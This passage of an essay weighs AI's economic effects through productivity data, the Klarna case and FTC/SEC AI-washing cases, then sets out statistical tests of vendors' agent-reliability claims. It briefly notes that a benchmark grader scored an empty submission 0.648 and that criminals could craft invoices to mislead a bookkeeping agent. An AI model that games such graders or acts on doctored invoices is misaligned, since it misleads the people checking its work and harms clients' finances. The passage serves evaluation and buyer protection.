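BLS's measure of labour productivity is output per hour worked. According to The Tribune, it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives average annual growth since 1947 as 2.1%.

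An effect of AI is hard to identify from a single year of productivity data, because growth varies so much from year to year. In February 2026, Ma's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, believed productivity had taken off after a doubling in 2025. But BLS's revised figures, given in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, show that productivity growth fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025. Total factor productivity varies even more, growing by 3.9% in 2021, falling by 1.1% in 2022 and growing by 1.6% in 2023, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*.

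The faster productivity growth since the pandemic may have little to do with technology. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the economist Philip Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and then let the extra workers go. Output kept growing at its old pace while hours grew much more slowly, so output per hour rose faster. By contrast, in the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%.

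Luck also compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of the measures predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cutbacks. This is good evidence against an early AI boom, but the detailed figures stop at 2024, before most firms had tried agents. Cutting surplus workers also can't explain fast growth indefinitely, because firms eventually run out of surplus workers to cut.

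Capital's share is the figure most worth watching. BLS put labour's share of output at 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, which leaves about 47% for everything else. At Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year, the rest would take another 70 years to reach 80%, which is close to his original date. But labour's share has recently fallen faster than that, dropping 1.1 points in six months from the 54.1% Hiring Lab gave for the first quarter. A few quarters don't make a trend, especially since BLS often revises its figures and profits were unusually strong. If labour's share kept falling by two points a year, though, Nordhaus's test would put the singularity in the 2040s.

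### From a faster task to a larger economy

More firms are using AI, but few report that it has made much difference to their results. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using it rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

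According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, one recent survey of workers found that use of generative AI at work had fallen, while two others found it still rising towards 50%. American firms expect their use of AI to grow little, whereas firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect an increase. The American firms' expectations are hard to reconcile with an imminent handover of work to agents, although firms may be poor at predicting what they will buy.

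A large productivity gain in one task can have a smaller effect on national output for several reasons. One is that the task may take up little of the working day. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in 5.7% of working hours in mid-2025. If it made those hours 30% more productive, total output would rise by about 1.7%. Spread over the two and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is roughly 0.7% a year, which would be valuable but hard to detect among swings as large as those of 2021 to 2023.

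The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up may also delay the finished work, as Narayanan argues about programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 account from MIT Sloan.

Finally, extra work raises economic output only if someone wants the result. The extra releases in the study brought no matching rise in downloads. If agents save the design studio's owner three hours a week on invoices, the studio's output rises only if she spends those hours on designs that clients will pay for. She may go home early instead, which improves her life but doesn't raise output.

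Falling prices reduce the gain further. When a product gets much cheaper and people buy only a little more of it, its share of spending falls, so later improvements to it affect the economy less. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus's first test is based on this process, which he found to be slightly stronger than the opposite effect over the long run.

These limits would matter much less if AI could do nearly everything. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that standard growth models predict explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, because firms could then build workers as they build machines. In one of its calculations, an AI system that does the work of an average employee costs about $15,000, and growth passes 30% if society saves a fifth of its output.

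They put the chance of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, because regulation or shortages of energy, land and other inputs could prevent it. Their argument implies that ordinary growth today is good evidence that AI can't yet replace labour broadly, or that firms aren't letting it, but poor evidence about what would happen if AI could and firms let it.

### Spending on AI and output from AI

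Figures for the AI industry itself look much more like a break. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, and near $70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. Anthropic's was more than $65 billion in August, according to one source cited by Reuters. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

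The two laboratories' reported revenue is less than half of one per cent of American output, which is more than $30 trillion a year. That revenue is also a cost to the businesses that pay it. Suppose the studio spends $2,400 a year on agents and sells the same designs at the same prices as before. The seller's output rises by $2,400, but statisticians subtract the studio's purchase from what the studio produced, so total output doesn't change.

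Investment in a data centre counts towards gross domestic product (GDP) when the centre is built, regardless of what its computers later produce. If a company builds one in America for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported equipment, American GDP is $4 billion higher that year. A construction boom can therefore raise growth before AI has produced anything, and growth will lose that support when building slows.

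The investment reflects how much the companies expect to earn. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. Their model can explain the spending planned up to 2027 only if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, thinks the companies are wrong. He calls the AI boom a bubble that can't last, because AI will do disappointingly little for overall productivity and the main firms can't recover their rising costs. Both arguments are about the future, and neither treats the spending as proof that AI has already paid off.

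### Klarna and the rehired staff

The payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a firm that seemed to replace people with AI and then began hiring people again. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and that Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human.

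Marcus uses the term "Klarna Effect" for employers boasting of cutting staff thanks to AI, then quietly rehiring. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report that large employers which had held back on hiring were planning to add people. Some executives cited the costs and limitations of AI as a reason, and others wanted to bring back workers they had laid off. But some of the earlier restraint came from economic uncertainty, so AI's shortcomings don't explain all of the new hiring.

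Klarna's record is also mixed. Its workforce roughly halved between 2022 and late 2025, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. Rehiring shows that the company cut too far in one department, but AI may still have done useful work there.

Layoff figures would miss most of a workforce reduction like Klarna's, because few people lost their jobs. If many companies shrank this way, hiring should fall. The Tribune reported that American employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million in September 2026, both little changed from August, and that job openings rose slightly.

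National totals can still hide losses in particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in their August 2026 study, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners for routine work. It is also compatible with Luck's finding that exposed industries look no different, since young workers are a small part of any industry.

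### Overstated or late

One explanation for why capability scores have risen so much faster than output is that the scores overstate what agents can do in a real business. Agents' low success rates on commissioned freelance projects support this. The other explanation is that the ability is real but firms need years to reorganise around it.

Electricity is the usual precedent for a delay. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but productivity in American factories didn't rise sharply until the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove every machine. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory to suit the work.

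Brynjolfsson describes the delay as a J-curve. Firms pay to retrain people and redesign their processes before they get much extra output, so measured productivity dips or stays flat at first. It rises later, in what he calls the harvest phase, as the investment starts to increase output. At the design studio, the dip would be the weeks the owner spends writing down rules she has always kept in her head.

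The comparison with electricity has two weaknesses. Unless its proponents say how long the delay should last, they can use the delay to explain away any disappointing figure, and one as long as electricity's would put AI's payoff in the 2060s. Also, when electricity did pay off, it produced a strong decade for manufacturing but nothing close to growth of 20% a year. Anyone who relies on this precedent is arguing for a large but ordinary technological revolution.

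The next few years of data should help to separate the two explanations.

| Figures | If AI's abilities are overstated | If the gains are late |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Growth falls back towards 1.5% a year once firms have no surplus workers left | Growth stays above 2% and output speeds up, as in the late 1990s |
| Industries that use AI most | They do no better than others | They pull ahead |
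| Companies reporting an effect on profits | The share stays near 37% as more of them use agents | The share rises a few years after they adopt agents |
| Software | More code, but few extra releases or downloads | Releases catch up, then downloads |
| Data-centre investment | Companies cut back because profits don't arrive | Profits grow enough to pay for it |

Comparing industries will probably be the most informative test, because a recession or a change in interest rates could move the national figures by itself. BLS's detailed data for 2025 and 2026 will be the first to cover a period when many firms used agents. If the heaviest users still show no advantage by about 2029, it will be much harder to blame the delay on reorganisation.

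## How to test a claim that a threshold has been crossed

A firm deciding whether to hand its bookkeeping to an agent can't wait until 2029 for industry statistics, but it can test the seller's claim within a few months. Sellers have found several ways to make a weak product look like a breakthrough, and a good test has to rule out all of them.

### How sellers inflate their claims

The easiest way to claim that a threshold has been crossed is to rename an existing product. The advisory company Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for selling existing chatbots, AI assistants and scripted automation as agents when they have little ability to act as agents. A script that emails every client whose invoice is 14 days late can be useful, but it would have sent a reminder to the design studio's client even though that client was waiting for a purchase order number.

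In June 2025, Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real". Gartner doesn't explain in the announcement how it counted them or what a company had to do to qualify. The announcement includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the question was how much their organisations had invested in agents, so the poll can't be the basis for the estimate. Gartner also sells advice to companies that are afraid of choosing badly. The estimate is an informed but now dated opinion that most of the companies had relabelled other products as agents.

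In a later survey of buyers, Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing technology leaders who were trying or using agents thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised performance. The agents may not be the only cause, since half of the leaders said their own organisations lacked the necessary technology and data.

Gartner (2026) gives buyers a more concrete test for supply chain planning. Autonomous software would have to draw up plans, pick the best one and carry it out without a person. Most products didn't do all three in May 2026, and Gartner said vendors who claimed to offer autonomous planning before 2027 were overstating what was possible.

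A company can also inflate a claim by staging a demonstration or choosing a favorable one. The truck maker Nikola published a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving down a road. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said the truck was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* recounts.

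A demonstration can mislead even if it is genuine. An agent that succeeds at a job 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The seller can film all ten and publish only the best.

People may also be secretly doing work credited to the AI. Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that he said used AI to complete purchases "without human intervention". Prosecutors and the SEC allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders. They also allege that he restricted access to the dashboard showing that rate and prioritised investors' orders so they would go smoothly. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

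He had claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. An order still reaches the customer when a contractor places it, so a success rate can be accurate without measuring what the software can do.

A rate also means little without the number of attempts. A seller can report 95% after 19 successes in 20 attempts or after 950 in 1,000, but the first result is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%. The rate also depends on the kind of task. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent tests on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, according to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency alleged that Workado's model had been trained only to classify academic writing.

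### What American regulators require

In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) confirmed that a seller must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim about a product before publishing it. A seller who writes "tests prove", for example, must have the tests. The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect.

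A seller who makes a claim without evidence breaks the law, even if evidence collected later supports it. If the claim turns out to be true, the FTC will often decide not to bring a case. According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, the seller must have "competent and reliable evidence" at the time of the claim. The order against Workado, since finalised, applies the same standard to AI detection and requires the company to keep its evidence.

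The rule protects firms that buy agents as well as consumers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases about exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the last eight concerned claims made to businesses. (The lawyer Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, puts the total at more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so they are probably counting different things.)

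In the most recent of DLA Piper's 13 cases, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" could pick up relevant conversations from smart devices and use them to target advertising. According to the complaints, the companies had no such tool and resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The FTC (2026) finalized the settlement in August, and the three companies must pay a total of $930,000. The smaller firms were also charged with supplying Cox with the misleading marketing material, which is relevant to anyone who writes sales material for resellers.

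The case closest to business agents is Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC (2025) alleged that customers, many of them small businesses, lost as much as $250,000 each. In March 2026 the company accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities, according to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). Much of the complaint was about promised earnings and refunds, and that part didn't depend on how well the AI worked.

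The SEC's cases concern what companies tell investors and clients. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia ($225,000) and Global Predictions ($175,000), for claiming AI abilities they didn't have. Later that year it charged the former head of the advertising company Kubient. In its share offering papers, Kubient claimed that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products, but the SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. The former head pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

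Quinn Emanuel points out that companies have generally settled such cases without admitting anything, so the exact legal limits are unclear. In mid-2026, Nate's case was the first that seemed headed for trial.

The FTC has also narrowed its approach. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. The agency said it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

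These cases give buyers some protection from lies but little help in deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. In most of them, the regulator said the advertised technology did not exist or did not do the work. None involved an agent that works as described but succeeds because of a new harness. "This agent closes your accounts without help" is plainly an objective claim about a product, but "We are in the singularity", said on a podcast, probably isn't, because nobody has defined what evidence would support it.

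### How much each piece of evidence should count

A piece of evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the method behind the earlier example of Musk's announcement, makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an agent is 99% reliable. An executive then says that it is. If the executive is 1.2 times as likely to say this when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 1.2 to 9, or a 12% chance. If instead an outside group successfully repeats the seller's test, and that is ten times as likely when the claim is true, the odds become 10 to 9, or a 53% chance.

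The table compares these with other kinds of evidence, each starting from a 10% chance that the claim is true. In the two rows about demonstrations, the agent succeeds 99% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The chances in the other rows are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
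| An executive says so | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| A successful demonstration, chosen from ten attempts | nearly 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Success on one attempt, announced in advance | 99% | 20% | 5 | 35% |
| An outsider repeats the result on the seller's own tasks | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| An outsider repeats it on new tasks | 80% | 8% | 10 | 53% |
| The seller won't give the number of attempts | 20% | 70% | 0.3 | 3% |

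The two demonstrations could look identical on video, but the announced one is far stronger evidence because a poor agent would probably have failed in public. The last row shows that an unpublished record can also be evidence, if a seller with a good record would normally publish it.

Ratios can be multiplied only when the evidence is independent. Two independent replications, each with a ratio of 10, would raise the buyer's probability from 10% to 92%. Five independent statements from executives, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise it from 10% to 22%. But executives read the same news and have similar reasons to be optimistic, so five such statements may be worth little more than one.

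People who start with different opinions can still agree on what would change their minds. Someone who gives the claim a 1% chance should move to 9% after one successful replication on new tasks and to about 50% after a second. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 91% after the first. They would still disagree for some time, but both would have reason to pay for the replications.

### What the three accounts predict

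The most useful observations are those on which the rival accounts of the autumn's agents differ most. The table describes pure cases, but a real product could be a mixture of them.

| Observation | Capability jump | Interface change | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model in the new platform | Does far worse than the new model | Does nearly as well as the new model | Does somewhat worse, as its age would suggest |
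| New model in the old harness | Keeps a gain well above the trend | Loses most of the gain | Keeps a gain about as large as the trend predicts |
| Tasks the seller has never seen | The large gain remains | The gain remains only where the new tools or connections help | A gain in line with the trend remains |
| Human interventions per task | Fall sharply under the same permissions | Fall when permissions or tools change | Fall a little with each new model |
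| Cost per accepted result | Drops suddenly when the model changes | Drops when the platform changes, even with an old model | Falls at about its earlier rate |
| Behaviour at release dates | Changes abruptly with a new model in the same platform | Changes abruptly with a new platform around the same model | Changes slightly at each release |

The tests in the first two rows best separate the model's contribution from the platform's. Earlier swaps gave such different results that the result for a new product is hard to guess.

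Intervention counts are easier to misread. They fall when an agent gets better, but they also fall when its owner stops checking its work, in which case mistakes turn up later. A firm that counts interventions should therefore also count the errors it discovers after the work is done.

Cost per accepted result is everything the firm spends on running, checking and repairing the agent's work, divided by the number of results it accepts. If 100 jobs cost $5 each to run and $10 each to check, and the firm accepts 80 of them, each accepted job costs $18.75. As with the adoption threshold, this cost can fall below a bookkeeper's price within a single month even when progress is steady.

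Telling a jump from steady progress always requires earlier results. Suppose an agent's failure rate fell from 8% to 4% to 2% in successive half-years. A rate of 1% six months later would be on trend. A rate of 0.2% at that point would be about 14 months early, because reaching it at the old pace would have taken about 20 months.

### The test in order

Each step prevents one way of inflating a claim, and the order matters because a seller who has already seen the results can adjust the earlier steps to fit them.

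1. State the claim so that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether a given result supports it.
2. Fix the number of runs and the pass mark before the first run.
3. Use tasks that neither the seller nor the model has seen.
4. Count every attempt and every human intervention.
5. Run the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one.
6. Have an outsider run the test and publish the result, whatever it is.
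7. Ask whether the seller will accept payment by result, or liability for failures.

The fifth step is necessary for anyone who claims that AI has crossed a threshold, but a buyer who only wants to know whether the product works can skip it.

### An agent that closes the accounts

Suppose a seller advertises an agent that "closes your monthly accounts unattended with 99% reliability". To close a month, a bookkeeper matches every bank payment to an invoice or bill, records costs from that month that haven't been billed yet, checks that the totals agree and locks the records.

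The advertised claim is too vague to test. If 99% refers to single transactions, a month with 200 of them would be free of errors only 13% of the time. "Unattended" might mean that nobody does the work, or that nobody even approves it. A version that someone could test would be:

*The agent receives a firm's bank records, invoices and bills and closes the month within three days. Nobody answers its questions, corrects it or approves anything. An accountant who doesn't know who did the work finds no error above $50. At most one close in 100 fails.*

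This claim is about the complete product, not the model inside it. Hardy and colleagues recommend deciding what a score should mean before spending money on more tests.

**How many runs.** Suppose the agent closes 50 months without a failure. That sounds convincing, but an agent that failed 6% of the time would also manage it about once in 22 tries. After n runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

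1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When an agent succeeds in all n test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is the rate at which n runs would all succeed only 5% of the time. For 50 runs the limit is 5.8%, so the test supports a claim of about 94% reliability, not 99%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

Requiring zero failures in 299 runs is a harsh test. An agent that is exactly 99% reliable would have only a 5% chance of passing, because the test is designed to give strong evidence that an agent is at least that reliable. The buyer can allow a few failures if she also requires more runs. Every row below gives the same protection against accepting an agent that fails more than 1% of the time.

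| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 99.5% reliable agent passes | Chance that a 99.9% reliable agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The buyer has to choose a row in advance. Otherwise the seller could stop at 299 if there had been no failures, and ask for 473 after the first failure.

The design studio closes its books 12 times a year, so it would need 25 years to complete 300 runs. An accounting practice with 100 clients could complete them in three months, or faster if it used past months that its staff had already closed and checked. The practice would have to remove later corrections from the old records, because those corrections reveal the answers. It should also choose clients who have never shared their books with the seller.

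The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but 12 monthly closes from one firm are not. An agent that misunderstands how a restaurant records tips may fail there every month. In the extreme case, where an agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given firm, 300 clean closes from 25 firms count as only 25 results. They would rule out failure at more than about 11% of firms, whereas 300 independent closes would rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Variety also helps when comparing models. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

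The accountant or software that marks the results needs a test too. In their trade-records benchmark, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues submitted a file with no records in it, along with a tidy summary and log, and the scoring software gave it 0.648 out of 1. The practice could slip in some blank accounts and some invented ones to see whether the marker rejects them. It should also run its existing bookkeeping software on the same months. If ordinary automatic matching closes nearly as many months as the agent, the seller's product may be good without being much of an agent.

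The worst result matters a great deal in accounting, and an average can hide it. After Zhang, Motaali and colleagues repaired their benchmark, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models on average, yet its worst score was zero. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. The practice should therefore report the largest error in dollars as well as the number of failures.

An agent that completes 95% of closes correctly has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 without a mistake. If the seller can quietly start again after each failed test, the chance of at least one perfect set of 50 in ten tests is 55%. The practice should announce each test before it starts and publish the abandoned ones. It should also log each time a person types a password, answers a question or corrects an entry. Under the rewritten claim, any such intervention makes the close a failure, even if the accounts are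 correct.

**Swapping the parts** shows whether a gain comes from the model or the platform it runs in. Suppose the agent, a new model in a new platform, passes with two failures in 628 runs. On the same months, last year's model fails ten times in the new platform, and the new model fails 150 times in the old platform. The platform would then account for most of the gain, and the seller could truthfully advertise a better product but not a leap in AI.

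Zhang, Xu and colleagues also accept a less demanding design for comparing models, in which researchers run every model in the same harness and disclose what it does, including how it chooses the information the model sees and how it checks the output. The harness may suit one model better than the others. In one comparison they cite, adding a single search tool changed which of two models performed better.

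An outsider should run the test, buying the product as an ordinary customer, ideally under another name. If the allegations about Nate are true, an investor who tried the app would have received unusually good service. The outsider also needs the right to publish without the seller's approval, because a favourable report with the awkward parts removed is much weaker evidence.

**Who pays for failure.** The losses a seller agrees to bear are evidence of how reliable it thinks its agent is. Suppose it earns $100 for each successful close and pays the client $2,000 for each failure. Ignoring running costs, it breaks even when the agent succeeds 95.2% of the time. A seller that agrees to these terms presumably expects a higher success rate than that, but it needn't believe the advertised 99%. The payment for each failure would have to be $9,900 to raise the break-even point to 99%.

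A new company might accept bad terms to win customers, with investors covering the losses, while a cautious one might refuse good terms for fear that clients will blame the agent for their own messy records. The promise must also be enforceable. Air AI promised refunds to customers who didn't earn a certain amount, often two or three times what they had paid, but the FTC alleged that it rarely paid them. Money held by a third party, or an insurer willing to cover the agent, would be better evidence than a guarantee on a website.

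### Rare failures and changing products

Passing this test would give little information about rare disasters. If the agent sends a client's entire balance to a fraudster once in 10,000 closes, there is only a 3% chance that this happens during 300 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. A seller with 1,000 client firms would complete that many closes in two and a half years and, at the assumed failure rate, could expect three disasters in that time. Limiting what the agent may pay without approval would protect those clients better than a larger test, but the agent would no longer be entirely unattended.

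Old accounts also contain only the tricks people have played on human bookkeepers. Once criminals know that an agent pays the bills, they can write invoices designed to mislead it, and they will keep trying until one works. A tester can hire people to attack the agent, but if they fail, that shows only that they didn't find a way to mislead it in the time they had.

The result applies only to the version the outsider tested. A seller can replace the model overnight, and some platforms choose a different model for each job, so an agent that passed in March may be running on a different model by June. The contract can require notice of such changes and a new test after each, using months the practice has kept back. A short retest would catch a sharp drop in reliability but could easily miss a gradual one. In 50 closes, an agent that is 99% reliable fails 0.5 times on average and one that is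 97% reliable fails 1.5 times, so a single retest can hardly distinguish them. The practice would do better to keep having an accountant check a random sample of closes every month and add up the results for each version.
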